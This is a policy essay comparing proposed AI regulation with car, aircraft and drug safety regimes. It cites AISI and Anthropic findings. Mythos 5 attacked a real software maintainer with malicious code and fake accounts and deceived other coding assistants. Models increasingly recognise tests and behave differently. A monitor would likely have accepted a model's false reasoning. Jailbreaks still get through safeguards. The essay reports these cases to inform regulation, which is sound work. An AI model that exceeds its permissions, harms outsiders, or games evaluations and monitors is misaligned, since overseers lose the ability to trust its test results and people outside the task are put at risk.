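The European Union's AI Act draws on product-safety law. For "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Most providers can do this themselves, much as American carmakers do. If they follow official European technical standards, the law presumes that they comply.

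The largest general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that high-risk status depends mainly on a system's purpose, while these models are covered because their abilities could cause widespread harm whatever their use. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval before releasing it.

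| | US cars | SB 53 in California | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standard? | NHTSA | The developer, in its own framework | The Act sets general duties, and a voluntary code gives details |
| Does the maker need permission to sell? | No | No | No |
| What must the maker report? | Safety defects, within five working days | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
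| Can the authority test the product? | Yes | The law sets up no testing program | Yes |
| Can the authority order a recall? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026. But the technical standards were late, and the Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to those dates in May 2026.

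### Where the AI laws are weaker

The biggest gap is the lack of a technical standard. Critics of the current approach, such as Wheeler in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, often object to letting companies regulate themselves. Carmakers certify their own cars, but they don't write the standards they certify against. Under SB 53, a developer mostly does both. A developer with a vague framework can follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

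A government would struggle to write a better standard today. It could forbid models from giving meaningful help with making a biological weapon, for instance, but that isn't an objective test, as a brake test is. Someone would have to decide how much help is too much, how skilled a user to assume, and how many attempts to allow. Without a known test to design for, as carmakers have, AI developers would have to guess how officials might interpret the rule.

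SB 53's reporting duties also apply at a later stage than those for cars. Waymo recalled its cars for entering closed lanes although it knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers do have to report some kinds of deception by a model before anyone is hurt. But learning of a theft is most useful while there is still time to prepare, so this part of the law seems badly designed.

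The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to fall under the law's main duties.

The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban resembled car law's idea of a defect, which also doesn't need a detailed technical standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

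Lawsuits could make the published frameworks more useful. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not having a working radio receiver, though many other tugs lacked one too. A developer that ignores a well-known voluntary standard could therefore lose in court even if its competitors do the same. The limits on what a company can pay would still apply.

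### Testing the comparison

A model that runs on its developer's own servers is easier to withdraw than a car. The developer can switch it off for everyone or go back to an older version the same day, while a carmaker has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a dealer. Switching a model off is also more reliable than trying to fix it, as Waymo's school-bus recall suggests. Published weights are much harder to withdraw than cars, because the developer doesn't know who has copies, and a user who likes what the model can do has no reason to delete it.

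Society can learn from AI accidents if they are common and each does limited harm. For example, if a model gives bad medical advice or deletes a company's files, people can report it and the developer can look for a pattern. Something like the quarterly reports that carmakers file with NHTSA would suit these harms well.

The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to learn about this way. Suppose the chance of one is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of getting through ten years without one is about 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. A regulator would therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about which figure is right, even though one is ten times the other. Near misses can help, but only if developers notice and report them.

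Another problem is that car safety statistics measure averages, and against a persistent attacker the average matters less than the weakest point. Licences, insurance and traffic police deal with bad drivers, most of whom aren't looking for the one situation in which the car will fail. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon is looking for that kind of failure in the model. Cutting injury crashes by 82% is a great success for a driverless car, but a safeguard that blocks 82% of dangerous requests would be poor. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about an 86% chance of getting through at least once. A developer can make this harder by banning suspicious users, at least on its own servers.

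### The case for stopping at this level

People who fear heavier rules have good reasons to prefer something like the American system for cars. Officials don't need to foresee every danger, because they can act on a defect that no standard mentions. This partly answers Amodei's worry that early laws would have listed the wrong requirements. New companies also don't need official approval before selling a product, so regulators have fewer chances to favor established companies or delay a product for political reasons.

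Newsom had some of these concerns when he vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that it would regulate models by their size and cost, even for harmless uses, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 followed a year later with lighter duties.

Delay can also cause deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modeling study, which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Similarly, an AI model that could help researchers develop medicines or find flaws in software does no good until it is approved.

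This is a strong argument for AI products whose failures resemble car crashes. But the RAND result depends on the new cars already being safer than the drivers they replace, and on each crash being small. Nobody has shown that the most capable models meet either condition. The car system would be more convincing for those models if governments first added what SB 53 lacks, especially independent testing, the power to order a model withdrawn and a duty to report dangers before anyone is hurt. None of these would require permission before release, so even people who oppose licensing could support them.

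## Aircraft: certifying a design and investigating accidents

In the United States, the FAA must approve a new airliner at several points before it carries passengers, and the agency can withdraw its approval later. Amodei named the FAA as a model for AI regulation, and the safety record helps explain why. Between February 2009 and January 2025, the major US passenger airlines and their regional partners had no crash that killed more than one person.

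### From application to grounding

The manufacturer applies for a type certificate and agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, the agency can fit the rules to the design by writing special conditions for a feature that the existing rules don't cover, granting an exemption, or accepting a different way to reach the same level of safety. AI regulators could use something similar, since they will keep encountering features nobody foresaw. But the FAA adds special conditions to an extensive set of general rules, which AI regulators don't have yet.

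The manufacturer then shows that the design meets each rule, using analysis, ground tests and flight tests. For example, the structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without failing, and a full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. FAA staff review the evidence, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years.

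A type certificate approves a design but doesn't authorize anyone to fly, as the textbook in GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* points out. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. A maker can get these more easily if it has production approval, for which the FAA audits the factory's quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, aircraft built under that approval can qualify "without further showing". An aircraft with an approved design can still be unsafe if it is built wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because the plane had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

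The FAA keeps monitoring an aircraft's safety after it enters service, which it calls continuing airworthiness. Manufacturers must report certain failures within 24 hours of confirming them, and airlines must follow approved maintenance programs. The agency can order every operator to inspect or repair a part, and in the worst case it can ground all aircraft of that type.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975 and has no power to make rules, so it isn't responsible for the FAA decisions it may criticize. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The Transportation Department has to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days.

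### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's guidance sorts possible failures of an airliner's systems by their consequences. A catastrophic failure is one that would usually destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board. It should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it.

Regulators derived the figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which is one accident in ten million hours. If an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each can happen at most a hundredth as often, or once in a billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

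Nobody could show this by flying the aircraft and waiting. Suppose failures occur at random, at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours, and a thousand aircraft would take 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

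So engineers calculate most of the answer instead. They understand how metal fatigues and how air flows over a wing, and they have service records for pumps, valves and sensors. They also use redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is badly wrong if the failures aren't independent, for instance because both sensors ice up in the same cloud.

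Software doesn't wear out, so it has no service record of this kind. Aviation instead controls how people write and check it. Under a standard called DO-178C, the developer traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests of that code, so that auditors can check the work. Kierans and colleagues recommend this as a model for documenting AI and argue that it has helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about liability. That may be true of airliners, but in 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to rewrite its certification rules for small airplanes, partly because the cost of the rules was keeping safer equipment out of them.

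### What AI has instead

An auditor can't trace a requirement through an AI model, because no engineer wrote the part that makes it refuse a dangerous request. Training produced billions of weights together, and no single weight has its own failure rate. Researchers can predict fairly well how more computing power will improve a model's average performance, but they are much worse at predicting which dangerous skills it will gain.

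Redundancy is the most promising substitute. A developer can put filters around a model and have a second model watch the first. But these safeguards may share a weakness. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write separate programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

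Something similar has already happened with AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, investigated an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made during one of its tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a comparable incident, which its monitor would probably not have flagged. The model had reasoned its way to the false conclusion that its actions were harmless, and the monitor would have accepted that reasoning, so both would have failed together, like the two iced-up sensors.

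AI is easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because testers can run thousands of simulated tasks at once. As before, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. AISI ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 300 simulated hacking exercises, and the model never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. That puts the rate below about 1% for exercises like these. The figure is rough because AISI ran each of 100 scenarios three times, so the runs weren't fully independent.

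A rate of 1% would be useless for certifying an airliner, but three million runs could in principle lower the limit to one in a million. It is harder to know whether the simulated tasks resemble real ones. An aircraft engineer can rely on a wing to behave the same way in a test as in service because the physics is the same, but an AI tester has no comparable guarantee.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

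The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees make findings on its behalf. They know the design well, and the government doesn't have to match their salaries. While on the manufacturer's payroll, they approve much of the evidence for the final certificate. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, a paper calling for outside evaluation of AI, Williams and Scurrell (2026) write that aviation rejects self-attestation by manufacturers, which is true of the certificate itself but not of much of that evidence.

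The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can go wrong. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing sought to amend that certificate for the MAX instead of applying for a new one. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

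Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing therefore didn't have to meet the strictest rule, that no single fault may cause the failure. Late in development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far as originally planned. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airlines would need.

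A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known of safety concerns but had not passed them on. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

The FAA failed in its response to the first crash as well as in its delegation. After that crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency ordered a change to the flight manual and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

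Congress tightened the system in December 2020. It gave the FAA more say over which employees may act on the agency's behalf, and penalized interference with those employees' work. It also barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency had checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots would react.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, because few people outside the companies understand the newest models. It would also have to decide which failures to treat as catastrophic. The MAX case suggests that this decision needs an independent review, because Boeing's rating determined how strict all the later checks on MCAS would be.

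### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a detailed proposal published with Amodei's essay, sets out rules mainly for the US federal government to adopt. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these thresholds every year. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but a developer that meets neither financial threshold would be exempt however capable its models were.

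The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that they have done so
- publish test results with each release that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards
- publish a report on their overall risk at least every six months, including any substantially riskier models they use internally
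- protect their weights and other systems against thieves and disloyal staff, and test those defenses
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days
- protect employees who report problems

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The developer could generally not restrict the contents of the review, except for confidential information.

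The evaluators could be private organizations. Amodei suggests that the government either authorize and inspect them, an approach known as regulatory markets, or do the evaluating itself. The framework recommends exploring a licensing system. Its remedies for companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator include government ratings of evaluators, money from a common industry fund, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. These would make an evaluator more independent than a Boeing employee acting for the FAA, but an outsider may not know what to ask for.

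This would change current practice, in which outside government testing depends on the company's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model and offers legislators a range of options. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could impose fines that grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the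 problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, except in emergencies. They could also stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Complying with the framework would not protect a company from lawsuits. Congress would override state laws only on subjects the federal rules covered, and only if those rules were at least as strong.

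| | US airliners | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The FAA | Mostly the developer, for four risks listed in law |
| Who checks? | FAA staff, and the maker's employees acting for them | An outside evaluator |
| When? | Before the design enters service | Regularly, but not necessarily before each release |
| Who can stop it? | The FAA, on its own judgment | An agency, for one of the listed reasons, possibly only through a court |
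| How soon must the maker report? | Within 24 hours for certain failures | Within 15 days |

The comparison with the FAA makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. Under type certification, an aircraft design cannot enter service until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer could release a new model between two outside reviews, and the agency would act afterwards if it found a violation. In this respect the proposal is closer to American car regulation, with compulsory audits added. The limit on the agency's own judgment would be especially strange for an aviation regulator. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model after a proper review, officials might have no grounds to act even if they could see the mistake.

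Anthropic has reasons for restraint. It acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, and suggests that lawmakers could begin with lighter enforcement and strengthen it later. That is sensible for the dangers the framework is meant to address, provided lawmakers do strengthen it. The second half of the document proposes ways to make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing important software, which would help even against models that American regulators couldn't reach.

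### When every version is a new design

According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a major change to a certified aircraft needs its own approval. This works because manufacturers rarely make major changes and usually know what they have changed. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and released Mythos 5.1 in September. By mid-November it had published the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's abilities and risks. At that pace, a model would be out of use before a five-year certification was finished.

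A light check on each small update wouldn't be safe either. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Despite the small change in version number, the two models behave like different designs on this measure. This change appears to be an improvement, but the next one might not be, and a regulator would have to test the model to find out.

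Copying a model is easier to regulate than manufacturing an aircraft. Every copy of the weights is identical, flaws included, so copying can't introduce a defect like the missing bolts.

### Attackers look for the weak point

Type certification mostly deals with weather, wear and honest mistakes. Aviation handles hijackers largely by other means, such as passenger screening, although the government required stronger cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks. For AI, misuse is one of the main dangers that certification would have to address.

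Safeguards have improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for an earlier model generation. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers still got through. A few hours of expert work would not put off a determined group that wanted a weapon, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without the expertise.

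A certificate based on last month's attacks therefore goes out of date even if the model doesn't change. The regulator would need to keep testing, and developers would need an equivalent of passenger screening, such as checking who gets access to the most dangerous abilities.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a wing, frontier models can increasingly detect whether they are being tested. This may be the most serious problem for the comparison with aircraft.

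AISI's investigators looked for two kinds of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, in which case the test overstates the danger. If it instead thinks someone is testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), it may behave especially well, and the test then understates the danger.

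| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Suspicion in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% of runs | Considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated that the results it received from its tools were fabricated in 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated this in 24% |

The newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. An FAA engineer would not certify a wing if its test results might not reflect its strength in flight.

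A model may also recognize tests more often than its writing shows. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that the purpose was at least partly to test alignment. Earlier AISI figures quoted in *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, show a larger gap. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

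Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43% of audit transcripts as cases where the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A regulator would need those estimates to judge what the 43% figure means for safety.

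The defeat devices that led Europe to tighten its car approvals were an earlier case of this problem. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory, but on the road some American models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Europe has since added on-road emissions tests.

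Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to cheat, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Prosecuting the people responsible, as happened at Volkswagen, would do little to prevent that. The road tests are a more useful precedent. A regulator could require developers to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy. This would reveal common faults, but not how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation that hasn't come up yet.

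Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. They could then look for things the model recognizes but doesn't say, or alter its internal activity during a test to see how its behavior changes. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to the most capable models, but that access doesn't clearly include the models' internal workings.

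A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 maintained that a real person was part of the simulation and attacked them. Teaching models to suspect tests less often might help, but they would also have to behave well when they do suspect one.

### Learning from accidents

Aviation's safety record owes a lot to reports of small problems. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The FAA and airlines can use the reports to fix confusing procedures before they lead to a fatal accident.

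AI has no incident record as complete as aviation's. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents of AI harm in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the laws require reports only of very serious ones. The totals are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI. An aviation regulator can divide accidents by flight hours, but the AI figures might rise simply because more people use the products.

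Anthropic's framework would improve on California's law by counting the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Its definition still misses important warnings. According to AISI's investigators, during a test in July 2026 Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations.

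On a plain reading, Anthropic's own proposal would probably not have required this event to be reported. The proposal covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if the model uses it against its developer. An aviation regulator would want to hear about such an event precisely because it ended without a disaster.

AISI and Anthropic did investigate it thoroughly. They shared findings and published separate reports, and AISI gave the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had also examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The model's written reasoning served as a kind of flight recorder, but a less trustworthy one, because the investigators had no clear way to verify it.

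They could also put the same model back in the same situation with the facts changed, which no air crash investigator can do. When they inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. All of this took place in a simulation, but engineers can learn much more about the cause from it than from a single transcript.

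The arrangement was still weaker than the NTSB's. AISI had run the test, with internet access deliberately switched on, and Anthropic had built the model, so each was partly investigating itself. METR's review depended on their cooperation. A permanent investigation board would need the legal power to obtain transcripts and rerun the model, and it should not also be the agency that approves models. Congress could create such a board without first deciding whether AI models need approval before release.

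## Drugs: proving safety before sale

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective, and the company has to supply the evidence. People who ask for "an FDA for AI" usually mean this rule. But the FDA's control starts years before sale, when the company wants to test the drug on people, and continues for as long as the drug is on the market.

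### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* outlines the main stages. In more detail, they work like this:

1. Laboratory and animal tests. The company looks for basic signs of danger, such as damage to the liver.
2. Permission to test on people. The company sends the FDA its results and its plan for human trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.
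3. Phase I. Typically 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose.
4. Phase II. Up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
5. Phase III. Roughly 300 to 3,000 patients take part, usually in a randomized comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment.
6. Review. FDA specialists examine the data and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for the patients who would take it. They aim to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug. They may instead ask for more studies, and a company that disagrees can appeal, as Biotility, a University of Florida training program, explains.
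7. Labeling. The label states the approved uses and doses along with the warnings. The company may promote the drug only for those uses.
8. Monitoring after sale. The company must report side effects. The FDA can require further trials, strengthen the warnings or withdraw its approval.

Because of the weighing in step 6, a drug can count as safe and still cause harm. The FDA will accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill.

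Monitoring is necessary because trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 of every ten million users would have the reaction.

Most proposals for regulating AI have no equivalent of step 2. A drug company that gave its employees an experimental drug without the FDA's clearance would break the law, while AI developers routinely let their employees use unreleased models. A rule that applied only from release would therefore be weaker than drug regulation in this respect, however strict its tests were.

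### How the burden of proof moved

At first, American drug regulation did not let the government block most drugs before sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the 1906 drug law only let the federal government inspect products already on sale and remove bad ones. Officials had to find a problem before they could act, much as they do with cars today.

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

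Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so an overworked reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing.

In 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each time she requested more, the 60-day review period restarted. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

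The 1962 law that followed required the FDA to actively approve a drug before it could be sold. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object. The law also required makers to prove that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. When the FDA applied this requirement to the drugs it had let through since 1938, it judged roughly a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective.

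An AI law could copy either version. Under a 1938-style rule, a developer could release its model if the regulator hadn't objected by a deadline. Under a 1962-style rule, it would have to wait for approval. Both put the burden of proof on the developer, but a slow regulator could let an unsafe model reach the public under the first rule and hold up a safe one under the second.

### Time, cost and failure

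The industry association BIO tracked drugs in trials from 2011 to 2020. Applied to 1,000 drugs entering Phase I, its success rates give these results:

| Stage | Drugs remaining | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I begins | 1,000 | 52% |
| Phase II begins | 520 | 29% |
| Phase III begins | 150 | 58% |
| Company applies for approval | 87 | 91% |
| FDA approves | 79 | |

BIO calculated that the successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organization, gives a lower figure of 8.5 years from early laboratory discovery to approval.

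Cost estimates vary even more. In 2025 RAND researchers put the median cost of a new drug at about $700 million and the average at $1.3 billion, including the costs of failures and tying up money for years. A 2016 estimate from Tufts University, based on confidential company data, was $2.6 billion.

The FDA rejects few drugs. Companies abandon most candidates before the agency decides, often because they don't work well enough. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. They also argue that the FDA's power to reject a drug makes companies test more than they otherwise would, and that a company with other drugs in development has a further reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

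AI developers sometimes abandon a product at a late stage too. According to *AI Godfather Hinton Proposes FDA-Style Approval for AI*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. But OpenAI set that standard itself and was free to lower it, while a drug company isn't free to lower the standard its drugs must meet.

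### The two errors

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug or delaying a good one. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, is a well-known example of the first mistake. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

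Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the harm from delaying a good drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one. Patients who die waiting rarely learn that the drug might have saved them, but an official who approves a bad drug may have to explain the decision to Congress.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried in 2019 to calculate how cautious the FDA should be. A standard trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that the best threshold would be about 25%, because patients have much more to lose from missing a good drug than from trying a useless one. For prostate cancer it would be under 2%, which is stricter than current practice.

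Some delay comes from a shortage of reviewers rather than from high standards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life from the earlier access, and lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

A similar calculation is possible for AI. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the best model already on sale. A one-month review before release is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than $1 billion. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the review has to lower the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ten-month review, like that of an ordinary drug, would have to lower it by more than 1 percentage point.

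When a new model is delayed, people lose only its improvement over existing models, because they can keep using the old ones. Many patients waiting for a drug have no such substitute. But AI improves so quickly that ten months of progress may be worth a lot.

Delaying a general release can also make an AI model less dangerous, which it does not do for a drug. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, defenders can use it to repair the flaws before attackers get access to the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving it first to a limited group of partners.

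### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

In 2016, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. Gary Marcus made a similar proposal to the Senate in 2023, and the proposed MONITOR Act contains an approval rule. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

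Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They list the conditions that make this possible for drugs and ask which of them hold for frontier AI.

Drug regulation depends on the product staying the same. A molecule doesn't change after approval, so reports from thousands of patients all concern the same drug. AI models change often, so reports about one version may be of little use in judging another.

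Regulators also need to know whom to regulate. This is easier because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. But the company that puts a model to use often didn't train it, and may lack the access or expertise to test it properly. Drug regulators can also rely on doctors and pharmacists to control how people use an approved drug, while AI has no equivalent profession.

Carpenter and Ezell think measurable risk is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong and have standard ways to measure harms such as liver damage. With AI, it may be impossible to list all the worst outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include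 a severe enough fall in house prices.

Finally, the regulator has to see what companies are doing and be able to stop them. Drug trials are hard to run in secret because they involve hospitals, patients and registration with the FDA. A developer can train and test a model with few outsiders noticing, though the largest training runs need so much computing power that data-center operators might detect them. The regulator may have no power over foreign developers. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

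Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, along with the science of clinical trials, and lighter AI rules could teach regulators how to design stricter ones. They also think countries could avoid competing to have the weakest rules, since European drug regulation used to be laxer than American regulation and then moved towards it. But they acknowledge a serious problem with learning gradually, because there might be no good way to recover if the worst risks materialize.

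The paper dates from 2024, and some of the conditions have improved since then. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government testing body, had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with five leading developers, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Hacking is probably the easiest severe risk to test for, because testers can check whether a model's attack works. Testing whether a model would escape human control is much harder, especially if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

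### Hassett's remark and the June order

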